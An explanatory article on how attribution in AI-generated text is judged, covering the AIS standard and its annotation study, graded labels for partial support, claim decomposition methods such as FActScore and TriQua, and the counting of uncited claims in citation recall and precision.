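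The definition includes a time *t* for claims that depend on the date. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was not attributable to the Wikipedia paragraph in 2010, but it has been since the end of November 2016, because the paragraph dates his death to 29 November 2001. However, the definition includes a time only for the sentence, not for the source. Suppose a summary written in late 2026 states that Orbán is Hungary's prime minister and cites an article from mid-2025. The article was correct when it appeared, but it cannot establish who holds the office in 2026. A careful reader would reject the claim, but an annotator who sees the two texts without their dates has no reason to.

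Missing context is the hardest case. ChatGPT's answer on extreme weather took both of its numbers, 25 of 219 events, from its source, but it misleads by implying that climate change had not intensified the other 194. Choi and colleagues deliberately exclude such implicatures. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the reply that its best result was reaching a final implies that it has not, but the rewritten sentence does not have to preserve that implication. AIS uses the same notion of meaning, so the weather answer seems to pass under a literal reading of the definition.

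The study's guidelines are stricter than the definition. They include a question from the ethics handbook of the US broadcaster NPR, which tells journalists to consider whether a source would agree with their interpretation. Rashkin and colleagues also count a text as not fully attributable if its wording is misleading or it lacks important context. The weather answer fails by these rules because it left out how few of the events had enough data for a judgment. One could reconcile the rules with the definition by allowing the generic hearer to reject a sentence for what it suggests, but the definition does not specify whether the hearer may do so.

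### How annotators applied the test

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, to find out whether people can apply AIS consistently. None of the annotators had a background in linguistics. Five of them judged each text, and the majority decided the final judgment.

The annotators first read the generated text without its source and decided whether they could understand all of it. If they could, they then saw the source and decided whether it fully supported everything in the text. For conversational answers, they also saw the earlier part of the conversation, since a reply such as "NBC" cannot be understood without the question.

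Hiding the source keeps annotators from filling in what an unclear text leaves out. People cooperate in conversation by filling gaps and overlooking small slips, and they are likely to do the same for a machine if they can see the missing information. For example, one summary reported that seismologists put "the magnitude" at 7.9 but mentioned no earthquake or place. An annotator who could see the article would know that this referred to the earthquake near Kathmandu and might not notice that the summary had left this out.

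Annotators had to ignore whether a text was relevant or well written, and whether its source was reliable. They could set a task aside if the text was garbled or the source required expert knowledge, such as a table of Krebs cycle reactions. The results may therefore not apply to medical and scientific summaries, where many sources require such knowledge.

Annotating summaries was slow. In the pilot, when annotators also had to justify their verdicts in writing, a summary took more than 11 minutes on average. By the end of the study it still took over four minutes, compared with 73 seconds for a conversational answer. Annotators in a later trial said reading the source was the slowest part. They could confirm a claim once they found the right passage, but had to read the whole document to reject one.

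### Results for answers and summaries

The study covered two datasets of conversations, one of news summaries and one of table captions, with 200 texts from each system. All of the systems are now obsolete, so the results matter mainly as a test of the method.

The researchers trained two sizes of the language model T5 to answer questions with the relevant document, and two to answer without it. Of the understandable answers, 87% to 88% were attributable with the document and 22% to 25% without it. The gap would have been much smaller if annotators had simply accepted anything plausible.

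For summaries, the researchers used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The table shows percentages. The study's AIS scores count only texts that annotators could understand, although a text that nobody can understand also fails the definition. The last column is therefore the product of the two scores, which is the share of all summaries that passed both stages.

| Writer of the summary | Understandable | Attributable, among the understandable | Passed both stages |
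|---|---|---|---|
| MatchSum, which copies from the article | 90.0 | 99.4 | 89.5 |
| Pointer-generator network, which copies and rewrites | 90.0 | 97.8 | 88.0 |
| BigBird, which writes abstractive summaries | 90.0 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
| Journalists | 86.0 | 54.1 | 46.5 |

The more a system copied, the more of its summaries were attributable, as the researchers had expected. Copying did not make summaries easier to understand, probably because a sentence taken out of an article can lose the context that explains it. BigBird's result looks far better than those in the BBC study, but this is weak evidence that BigBird is the better system, because CNN and Daily Mail summaries stay closer to the wording of their articles.

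The journalists' summaries did worst. They were bullet points published with the articles, and some relied on a headline, a picture or what regular readers would know. In one, the journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its division. The article did not mention this, perhaps because anyone who followed the sport already knew it.

### How far the annotators agreed

Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was between 0.69 and 0.79 for whether a source supported a text, with summaries at the low end, but only 0.46 for whether a summary was understandable.

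Two of the researchers also judged 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers. The annotators agreed with them fairly well on whether the source supported a summary (alpha 0.61), but no better than chance on whether a summary was understandable (alpha −0.04). The two researchers were generally stricter, so the annotators' consistency with one another partly reflects a shared leniency acquired through the same training and feedback.

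The 2023 version adds a trial of other task designs with new, untrained annotators. One group judged summaries without the question about understandability, another used a five-point scale and a third judged each sentence separately. All the designs ranked the summarization systems in the same order, and none differed significantly from the original in how often the majority agreed with the experts.

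Agreement between the untrained majority and the experts was low with every design. They matched on 27 of 50 summaries with the original design and on 26 to 31 with the alternatives. It is therefore safer to use AIS to compare systems than to judge a single summary, especially when the annotators have little training.

The trial also weakens the case for the first stage. Hiding the source may make people stricter about unclear writing, but dropping the question did not noticeably change the verdicts on support. However, some annotators reported spending longer on incoherent summaries when the question was dropped.

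### One unsupported detail fails the whole text

Under AIS as the study applied it, a text passes only if the source supports all of it. In an example from the guidelines, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, so the answer "1904" passes but "late 1904" fails. Another answer names six basketball players as four-time winners of an award, but the source credits only two of them with four wins and the others with three. This answer also fails, so AIS gives the same result for one unsupported word as for four wrong names out of six.

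The rugby summary also fails as a whole, although the article confirms the score, the opponent and the club chairman's view of the salary cap. The only objections are to the nickname and to a stadium that the article does not mention. The Orbán answer would fail too, and would get the same score as an answer that Yle's article did not support at all.

The rule also puts long texts at a disadvantage. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A summary with three claims then passes with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, and one with ten claims passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real errors are not independent, but longer summaries still pass less often. AIS scores for one-sentence answers and long summaries are therefore not comparable, even for the same system.

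Rashkin and colleagues defend judging the text as a whole because claims that are each accurate can mislead when combined. A summary might report two real events in the wrong order, or move a sentence so that "he" refers to a different person. An annotator who checks each claim alone could miss both errors. A yes-or-no question is also simpler to answer.

The AIS paper acknowledges that some uses call for a finer measure and that AIS does not distinguish between types of error. It leaves users of the measure to decide how freely a system should rewrite its sources. In the paper's trial, people using the five-point scale found the task easiest, though they took longer over partly supported texts. Other researchers have since developed graded labels for partial support, and citation scores that build on AIS.

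The strict rule remains in use. *SEVA* (2026), a system that checks claims against sources, includes an example in which a claim describes a study with "500 participants from 12 countries", but the source has 500 volunteers from 8 nations. SEVA marks the number of participants as supported and the number of countries as unsupported, and proposes changing 12 to 8, but still labels the claim as a whole "Not Attributable". Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, likewise define their task as finding the sentences that fully support an answer. *LAQuer* instead applies AIS to each fact separately and averages the verdicts.

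The strict rule is useful to readers as a warning. If a text passes, no part of it needs a second source. A fail is much less informative, because the reader still has to find out which part lacks support and how much it matters.

### Attribution and truth

AIS tests whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Under its guidelines, annotators should not consider whether the source is correct or trustworthy. If a web page gives the opening year of the Marley museum as 1987, an answer that repeats this and cites the page is attributable, even though the museum opened in 1986. A true answer can also fail the test. The answer that the New York subway opened in late 1904 is correct, since it opened in October, but it is not attributable because its source gives only the year.

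Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to separate measures. They consider checking a text against a known source necessary but not sufficient for ensuring the text's quality. Judging attribution separately is practical because an annotator needs only two texts, whereas judging truth may require research into the subject. It also helps show where an error came from. If a false claim passes AIS, the source is bad, and the developer should look at how the system selects its pages. If a false claim fails AIS, the error more likely arose in the writing.

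The two kinds of measure can also be used together, because a claim is true if a correct source entails it. But a high AIS score alone does not measure how many of a system's claims are true, because the system could be accurately repeating unreliable pages.

The test also checks a weaker claim than most answers make. "According to this page, the museum opened in 1987" is true if the page gives that year, even if the page is wrong. But an assistant usually writes that the museum opened in 1987 and adds a link. Readers will take that as a claim about the museum, and it can pass AIS even if it is false.

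## Partial support: claims that go further than their source

A source partly supports a statement when it supports some of what the statement asserts but not all of it. The Orbán answer fails AIS outright, but most readers would want to distinguish it from an answer with no support.

The table compares ways a claim can go further than its source. Each sentence in it cites only this invented source: "In a randomised trial of 120 adults with mild asthma, the drug reduced attacks over eight weeks."

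| Fault | Sentence that cites the trial | What the source does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | The drug reduced attacks and hospital stays. | Fewer hospital stays |
| Added detail | The drug, an inhaled steroid, reduced attacks over eight weeks. | The type of drug |
| Dropped condition | The drug reduces attacks in adults with mild asthma. | An effect beyond eight weeks |
| Wider scope | Over eight weeks, the drug reduces attacks in people with asthma. | An effect in children or in severe asthma |
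| Stronger certainty | The drug is certain to reduce attacks in adults with mild asthma over eight weeks. | A guarantee |
| Added causal link | The drug reduced attacks by calming inflammation in the airways. | The mechanism |
| Conclusion from several sources | The trial was shorter than the six months that regulators require. | The regulators' rule |

An unsupported addition can be a separate result, such as fewer hospital stays, or a detail inside an otherwise correct claim. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, describe an answer that named Macquarie Island as the most humid place in Australia and added that it lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supported the humidity claim but not the location.

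A dropped condition also widens a claim, as in the dulaglutide summary, but it is harder to notice. A missing "over eight weeks" leaves no words in the summary for a reader to compare with the source, as they could with "people with asthma".

In the causal example, the unsupported part is the added mechanism. The effect is supported, because the source uses the causal verb "reduced" about a randomised trial. If the source had reported only an association, as the study of gestational diabetes did, even "reduced" would go too far.

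The sentence about regulators is fully supported only if the writer also cites the regulators' rule. But adding a second citation doesn't always help. For example, one trial of each treatment would not support "The drug works better than the standard inhaler", because the patients in the two trials may have differed.

The same problem can arise within one document. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct answer about Alberic III that needed three consecutive sentences to support it. The model cited only the sentence that named him and left out those that established the relationship in question.

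### Comparing the strength of claims

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, collected pairs of claims about the same cited passage, one supported by the passage and one slightly too strong. According to one passage, men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, but the stronger claim is that they were. Another passage describes a trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, but the stronger claim covers patients with status epilepticus in general.

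The pairs vary in five ways: the relation between two things (such as association or cause), certainty, scope, time and numerical precision. A claim is too strong if it goes further than its source in any of these. For example, one passage puts Ebola's R₀, the average number of people one patient infects, at around 1.5 to 2.0, which does not support the claim that it is 2.0. Similarly, a dated report does not support a claim about the present.

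Strength in this sense is a partial order, so some pairs of claims cannot be ranked. "The drug may reduce attacks in all patients" is less certain than "The drug will reduce attacks in adults", but it covers more people. Putting every overstatement on a single scale would require deciding how to weigh certainty against scope.

### Which faults are most common

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, counted four kinds of fault in medical answers. They had 14 language models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotes alone supported the claim. Across all the models, 3,145 claims fell short:

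- 2,725 (87%) added something that the quote did not contain
- 293 (9%) made a finding or recommendation stronger
- 115 (4%) applied it to more people
- 12 (0.4%) turned an association into a cause

In a typical addition, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not when to start.

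These figures measure support from the quote alone. When the researchers had the judge search the sections of the guideline that each model had read, it found support for many of the additions. For Claude Opus 5, the share of claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. Most of its additions therefore came from the guideline, but the model had not quoted the right line. A verdict of partial support can depend on how much of the source the judge is given.

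The low count for causes may not hold for other subjects, because clinical guidelines consist largely of recommendations and contain few associations that a model could misstate as causes.

### What "partial" means in different schemes

Evaluators label such faults differently from study to study. The simplest graded scheme has three labels: full, partial and no support. Liu, Zhang and Liang used it in their 2023 study of search engines. As Zhang, Yuan and colleagues restate the definitions, a source fully supports a statement if it backs every detail, and partially supports it if it backs some details but contradicts or does not mention the rest. Of the 12,681 pairs of statements and citations in the 2023 study, 1,445 (11%) were labelled as partial support.

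The AttrScore scheme in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has three labels, none of them for partial support. A statement is attributable if the source fully supports it, extrapolatory if the source lacks the information to settle it, and contradictory if it conflicts with the source. For example, Bing's answer that Germany's unemployment rate in 2020 was 4.31% was contradictory because the page it cited gave 3.81%. Yue and colleagues sort by type of error so that users and developers can see what went wrong. They concede that a complex statement may blur the categories but consider this very rare. However, a long sentence can easily contain one detail that the source omits and another that it contradicts, and so fit both error labels.

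AttrScore also checks a claim against one source at a time. The sentence about regulators would be extrapolatory when checked against either the trial or the rule alone, although the two together support it.

In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) label Wikipedia sentences by how well the pages they cite support them. A language model first splits each sentence into subclaims, and annotators label each subclaim as supported, partially supported or not supported. If all the subclaims share a label, the sentence gets that label too. Otherwise it is partially supported. In one part of the dataset, 54.7% of the sentences were partially supported. This is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole, because the researchers kept only 16.3% of the original set, after removing sentences that were simple or that a basic NLI model classified as fully supported.

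SemanticCite, a tool for checking citations in scientific papers, uses "partially supported" more narrowly. Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, reserves the label for a claim whose core is in the source but which lacks a nuance or qualification. There are also labels for supported, unsupported and uncertain claims. His own examples show how hard it is to keep these apart:

- "Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction" in cardiovascular risk is partially supported by a source that reports up to 50% in some studies.
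- "Drinking coffee cures cancer" is unsupported by a source in which compounds in coffee may lower the risk of some cancers.
- "Vitamin D supplementation prevents all cases of osteoporosis" is uncertain, given a source that describes varying effectiveness.

All three claims turn a limited or tentative finding into an absolute one, though to different degrees. The source on vitamin D is no more ambiguous than the other two and plainly does not support the word "all".

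LongBench-Cite is a test of cited answers about long documents. Its instructions for the LLM judge, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues reprint, count a statement as partially supported only if the source supports more than half of it. But the instructions then give an example in which the source supports one of a statement's two key points, which is exactly half.

Other schemes classify partial support differently. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) separates insufficient evidence from irrelevant evidence. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which compares claims in computer science papers with the papers' own results, labels a claim overstated when the results support only a weaker or narrower version of it. Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews uses five labels.

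### Four sentences under five schemes

The table applies five of these schemes to sentences that cite the asthma trial. The labels come from the published definitions, not from annotators.

| Sentence | Full/partial/none | AttrScore | WiCE | SemanticCite | LongBench-Cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced attacks and hospital stays. | Partial | Extrapolatory | Partial | Unclear | Partial by the example, none by the definition |
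| The drug reduced attacks, hospital stays and deaths. | Partial | Extrapolatory | Partial | Unclear | None |
| In an eight-week trial of 210 adults with mild asthma, the drug reduced attacks. | Partial | Contradictory | Partial | Unclear | Partial |
| The drug is certain to reduce attacks in adults with mild asthma over eight weeks. | Partial | Extrapolatory | Partial | Partial | Partial |

SemanticCite's definitions cover a claim that omits a qualification and a claim that is absent from the source. They do not specify how to treat a sentence that joins a supported claim to an unsupported one, which is the most common case in the medical answers. Under LongBench-Cite, adding "and deaths" to the sentence about hospital stays changes the label to "no support", although the source supports the part about attacks as well as before.

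A rate of partial support therefore means little without the definition used. Some researchers also merge the labels later. For example, *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) used AttrScore but combined its two error labels into "not attributable", which discards the distinction AttrScore was meant to record.

### Splitting a sentence into claims

WiCE's rule and LongBench-Cite's threshold both depend on dividing a statement into parts. The usual method is claim decomposition: splitting a text into claims, as Xu and colleagues did with AI Overviews, and checking each one against the source. *FActScore* (2023) made this into a score for long texts such as biographies. It calls the parts atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each convey one piece of information. If *A* is the set of atomic facts in a text, the score is

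(number of facts in *A* that the source supports) ÷ (number of facts in *A*).

According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, the method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Splitting is meant to remove the need for a subjective "partial" label, since a small enough fact should either pass or fail. This only partly worked in WiCE, where annotators still found 18.2% of the subclaims partially supported after splitting.

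A larger problem is that the score depends on where one splits. Take the sentence "The drug, tested in 120 adults, reduced attacks over eight weeks and hospital stays." It can become two claims:

- The drug, tested in 120 adults, reduced attacks over eight weeks. (supported)
- The drug reduced hospital stays. (not supported)

This gives a score of 1/2. It can also become four:

- Researchers tested the drug in 120 adults. (supported)
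- The drug reduced attacks. (supported)
- The reduction in attacks was over eight weeks. (supported)
- The drug reduced hospital stays. (not supported)

Now the score is 3/4, though neither the sentence nor the source has changed. If a sentence contains one unsupported claim and the method splits it into *n* parts, the score is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Every part has equal weight, so the number of adults in the trial counts as much as the false result about hospital stays.

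*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates good and bad ways to split a sentence into claims with the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If the split yields only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the sentence scores 100%. Splitting it into "was a French mathematician" and "was a philosopher and food critic" gives 0%, because each half contains an error. Splitting it into one claim for each of the four attributes gives 50%. Some splits also add claims that the sentence never made, such as that Babbage was an engineer. He was one, so this error would raise the score.

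Wanner and colleagues then compared splitting methods on biographies of 500 people that each of 12 language models wrote. The methods extracted between 20.0 and 42.3 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, and the same biographies received different FActScores depending on the method. The method that extracted the most follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, reducing a sentence to properties of single things and relations between two things. Although its claims were the smallest, it produced lower scores than most of the other methods. Finer splitting raises the score when the errors stay together in one claim, as in the asthma sentence, but real sentences often contain several errors, which finer splitting puts into separate claims.

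The researchers recommend checking each claim split from a sentence against that sentence and discarding any claim it does not support. One splitting method, based on grammatical analysis, turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". The check removes such unsupported claims but cannot restore claims that the splitting method missed.

### How splitting loses context

Splitting a sentence into small claims can also remove qualifiers that made it true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting it completely produces the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that includes the overseas departments would give a higher number, so a checker could reject a claim that was correct in its original sentence. But if the sentence is left whole, an error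 in the year is enough to make the entire sentence fail.

TriQua checks a core claim together with its qualifiers but scores each one separately. The French sentence has a core (the population) and two qualifiers (the year and the exclusion), so a wrong year gives a score of 2/3. The checker also marks which component is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for VeriScore, a method that keeps qualifiers inside whole claims.

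The human scores were also shares of equally weighted atomic facts, so this comparison cannot show that the partial credit is fair. A qualifier can determine whether the core is right at all. If a summary of the asthma trial states that the drug reduced attacks in children, TriQua could mark the core as supported and only "in children" as unsupported, for a score of 1/2. But the trial included no children, so it provides no evidence for the claim a parent would act on.

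Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, a problem that AIS solves with the explicature. In *CREDENCE* (2026), the second half of a sentence about Albert Einstein becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and a further step has to replace "He" with his name.

Rashkin and colleagues judge a text as a whole because of the opposite error, in which accurate claims mislead in combination. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name shared by more than one person. Wikipedia supports each atomic fact, so the paragraph has a FActScore of 100%, but it misleads readers about who the facts are about. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth. Even a split that preserved the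 claim's truth might lose what the original sentence implied.

### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

Kamoi and colleagues found that splitting helped existing NLI models judge long claims, but later results have been less favourable. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Hu, Long and Wang noted in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) that some studies report gains and others losses. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger list the typical errors Hu and colleagues identified: lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning.

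*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It tested real-world claims for which people had picked out the evidence for each part. Splitting claims into parts helped when the checker received that evidence and judged the parts reliably. It made no difference or did harm when the evidence was matched only to the claim as a whole, or when many of the verdicts on the parts were wrong.

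Checking a claim in parts can also distract the checker. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) had language models check numerical claims using yes-or-no questions about each aspect, and accuracy fell. Some questions concerned side issues, and the models' reasoning drifted towards them. For the asthma sentence, asking whether a trial of 120 adults is large would be such a distraction.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to keep the benefits of both approaches. Its system divides a claim by who, what, when, where, why and how, finds passages for each part, and then scores those passages against the full claim. The second scoring helps when a passage matches one part but has little to do with the claim as a whole. It does not solve cases where a passage supports the claim but information outside the passage defeats it. The paper labels these cases "undercutter", which would suit the weather answer that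 left out how few events had enough data.

Splitting a sentence is therefore more useful for locating an error than for deciding whether the sentence passes. A checker that splits sentences should also compare each whole sentence with the source.

### Pass or fail, or a grade

The argument for treating partial support as failure is that readers cannot tell which part of a claim the source supports. They may open the source, find support for one part, and stop there, as with the CNN page about the James Webb telescope. Even labeling the sentence "partially supported" would not help, because the label does not show which part is unsupported.

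Counting partial support as success also hides large differences between systems. In the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the quotes at least partly supported 99.8% of GPT-5 mini's quoted claims and 99.4% of Kimi K3's, but fully supported 79.0% and 33.8%, respectively.

Counting only fully supported claims can also be misleading, because it treats partly supported claims the same as unsupported ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on this measure, with full support for 44.1% of its quoted claims compared with 37.8%. But 17% of Haiku's quoted claims had no support at all, compared with 0.3% of Opus's. Opus's quotes often lacked a detail from the claim but were almost never irrelevant.

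The main argument for grading support is that some errors are more serious than others and need different repairs. Haan advises writers to add the missing qualification to a partially supported claim, but to remove an unsupported one or find another source for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues make a similar point about automatic checkers. Rejecting both "may help" and "will help" may be safer than accepting both, but a checker that rejects both cannot show a writer which wording the source supports.

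Most grades, however, measure how much of a sentence has support, not how serious the unsupported part is. A small part can matter most. Suppose a summary states that in an eight-week trial of 120 adults with mild asthma, the drug reduced attacks and proved safe in pregnancy. The source supports four of the five points, but the unsupported claim that the drug is safe in pregnancy could harm someone. A threshold of one half, or a score of 4/5, makes this sentence look better than "The drug, an inhaled steroid, reduced attacks", where the unsupported detail may be harmless.

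One could grade the severity of an overstatement directly. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores the exaggeration in research claims from 0 to 1, where 1 is a strong misrepresentation of the evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues sorted 198 overstatements into three levels of severity, but 155 fell in the middle level. Severity also depends on the reader. A missing "over eight weeks" matters more to a doctor deciding on long-term treatment than to someone who wants to know what the trial was about. A score of 0.4 also does not show the reader which words overstate the evidence.

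For readers, a claim should pass only if its source fully supports it. A developer or editor correcting the text needs to know what kind of error it contains and where.

### Marking the unsupported words

Marking the words that go further than the source would help both groups. In WiCE, annotators marked about a quarter of the words in partially supported subclaims as unsupported. If "and hospital stays" is marked in "The drug reduced attacks and hospital stays", a reader can keep the rest of the sentence. Marking words also makes the number of claims less important, because the same words are marked whether the sentence is split into two parts or four.

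Marks work best for additions, which made up most of the faults in the medical answers. They also work for overly strong words such as "certain to". They are less useful for a conclusion that needs two sources, because every word may be right and only a citation missing.

Dropped conditions are the hardest errors to mark because the fault is an omission. In "The drug reduces attacks in adults with mild asthma", one could underline "reduces", but few readers would gather that the trial lasted eight weeks. The checker has to supply the missing words, as in "Over eight weeks, the drug reduced attacks in adults with mild asthma." Wang, Wang and colleagues include a corrected wording with each of their overstated claims, but they did not test how well automatic systems can produce one.

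## Uncited claims, and how citation scores count them

A sentence is partly supported when the source it cites supports only some of what it says. An uncited claim, such as Perplexity's list of Putin's children, has no cited source to check it against. The missing citation is a fault only if the claim needed one, so researchers who score cited answers must first decide which claims need citations.

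### Which claims need a citation

Liu and colleagues take the strictest position in their study of search engines. They want a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". A generated statement may be wrong even if it sounds familiar, and what is obvious to one reader may be new to another.

Their instructions to annotators extend the rule to claims that nobody could realistically check. "In February 2023, LeBron James took 261,960 total breaths" needs a citation because it is either true or false, though no page is likely to settle it. "Thanksgiving dinners usually taste bad" needs one too. Only questions, commands, hypothetical scenarios and first-person statements are exempt. The first-person exemption leaves a loophole, because adding "I believe that" to "The moon landing was staged" removes the need for a citation.

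Pairs of annotators agreed in 94.6% of cases on whether a statement needed a citation. But nearly every sentence the search engines wrote needed one under this rule, so annotators who always answered yes would also have agreed.

Wikipedia's policy requires sources for claims that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, which leaves out most common knowledge. In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) explain that a sentence about the size of London's economy in 2019 needs a source, while one about the plot of *Avatar* doesn't, because the film itself is the obvious source.

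Wikipedia's editors apply the policy differently across languages. Quaremba and colleagues collected sentences from featured articles, the ones editors rate most highly, in 18 languages. Fewer than 2% of the English sentences had no citation, compared with 31% of the German ones. Wikipedia's rule also relies on editors who can challenge a sentence and wait for someone to fix it. An AI assistant writes for one reader at a time, so it would have to predict which claims that reader might doubt.

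Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. People chose medical sentences 57% to 76% of the time, depending on the kind of sentence they were paired with, and sentences with numbers 61.9% of the time. Ando and Harada also list personal names among the things people typically want cited, but people chose sentences with names only 51.7% of the time, barely more than chance.

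The best of the 11 language models in the study matched the human choice 62.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the models had a stronger preference than people did for sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed", perhaps because such tags are common in their training data. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed, and 62.7% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it seems.

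Ando and Harada argue against citing everything. They point to earlier research in which too much information left people less satisfied and made their decisions worse, and they would reserve citations for the most important content. Their experiment can help rank sentences by how much they need a citation, but it can't determine how many need one, because participants had to choose one sentence from each pair even if they thought both needed a source, or neither did.

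### Openings, conclusions and the writer's own inferences

Some sentences seem to need no citation because they only introduce or repeat what other sentences establish. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a track for cited answers, and its organizers provide a useful example. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, print an answer by the model Qwen3 32B about the effects of sport on society. Four of its 13 sentences have no citation:

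- The opening sentence lists the topics to come.
- Another introduces the topic of inclusion and mentions unequal access to leadership roles.
- The next states that Black women are underrepresented in sports such as field hockey and golf, and that Title IX, a US law against sex discrimination in education, has not fully addressed the lack of diversity among coaches.
- The last calls sport a reflection of society's values.

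A source for the field hockey claim would help a reader much more than a source for the list of topics. But TREC counts every uncited sentence as unsupported, so all four lower the score equally. Even if the other nine sentences had perfect citations, at most 9/13 (69%) of the answer's sentences would count as supported.

Exempting openings and conclusions is risky because writers generalize in these sentences. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer that opens with the uncited claim that Taylor Swift's age "has significantly influenced her relationships". The cited sentences after it report that an age gap strained one relationship and that a partner felt the gap in another. These two cases do not establish the general claim. An exemption would be safe only for a claim that the cited sentences entail, and someone would still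 have to check whether they do.

A system's own inferences raise a similar problem. If the system subtracts one cited date from another, it can cite both pages again, but a value judgment is harder to cite. In the guidelines by Liu and colleagues, a user asks whether it is wrong to exaggerate in a letter of recommendation, and the answer begins "Yes, it is wrong". A web page can show that somebody holds this view, but it can't establish that the view is correct. The system should therefore name who holds the view, which turns the judgment into a claim that a source can support.

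The strict rule is still the most workable for scoring. It penalizes some harmless sentences, but each exemption would require annotators to judge how important or obvious a sentence is, and they would probably disagree about that far more often.

### How much text one citation covers

Whether a claim counts as cited can depend on how much text a citation marker is taken to cover. Liu and colleagues apply each marker to the whole sentence that contains it and to no other sentence. In their example, "Blueberries, cherries, and grapes grow on trees", there is a marker after each fruit and a fourth at the end. All four count as citations for the entire sentence, though a reader would take the one after "cherries" to be about cherries.

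Quaremba and colleagues use a wider rule for Wikipedia. If a paragraph ends with a citation, they treat every sentence in the paragraph as cited.

Whether a claim counts as uncited can depend on whether a citation marker covers only its own sentence or the whole paragraph. Liu and colleagues include an example, an answer about compulsory recycling, in a screenshot of their annotation tool. One sentence cites a page on climate and energy, the next claims without a citation that recycling creates jobs and lowers the cost of managing waste, and the last is a cited sentence about air pollution. The claim about jobs is uncited if markers cover only their own sentence. If the final marker covers the paragraph, the claim has a citation, but a page about air pollution may well not support it. Readers can't tell from the answer which rule applies.

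### The formulas for recall and precision

Liu and colleagues score an answer in two ways. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support:

citation recall = (statements that their citations, taken together, fully support) ÷ (statements that need a citation).

Annotators judge support with the AIS test, so a statement without citations fails.

Recall alone would reward a system for citing every page on the internet after every sentence. Citation precision counters this by measuring the share of citations that support their statement:

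citation precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*.

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that partly support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. For example, a sentence might list two health benefits of cycling and cite a page for each. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but the system has combined them correctly, so both citations count toward *P*.

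These scores require human annotators. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated them in a benchmark called ALCE, short for Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation. An NLI model replaces the annotators, and its verdicts on recall matched human ones about 85% of the time. Let φ(*p*, *s*) be 1 if the model finds that the text *p* entails the sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be the set of passages that *s* cites. Then:

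- The sentence has recall 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with all the passages in *C* joined into one text. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, *c* does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it without *c*.
- The citation has precision 1 if the sentence has recall 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

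ALCE averages recall over the sentences of an answer and precision over its citations. It doesn't penalize a system for citing two sources that each support the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues allow this because human writers often add a second source for credibility, and readers may welcome one for something like medical advice.
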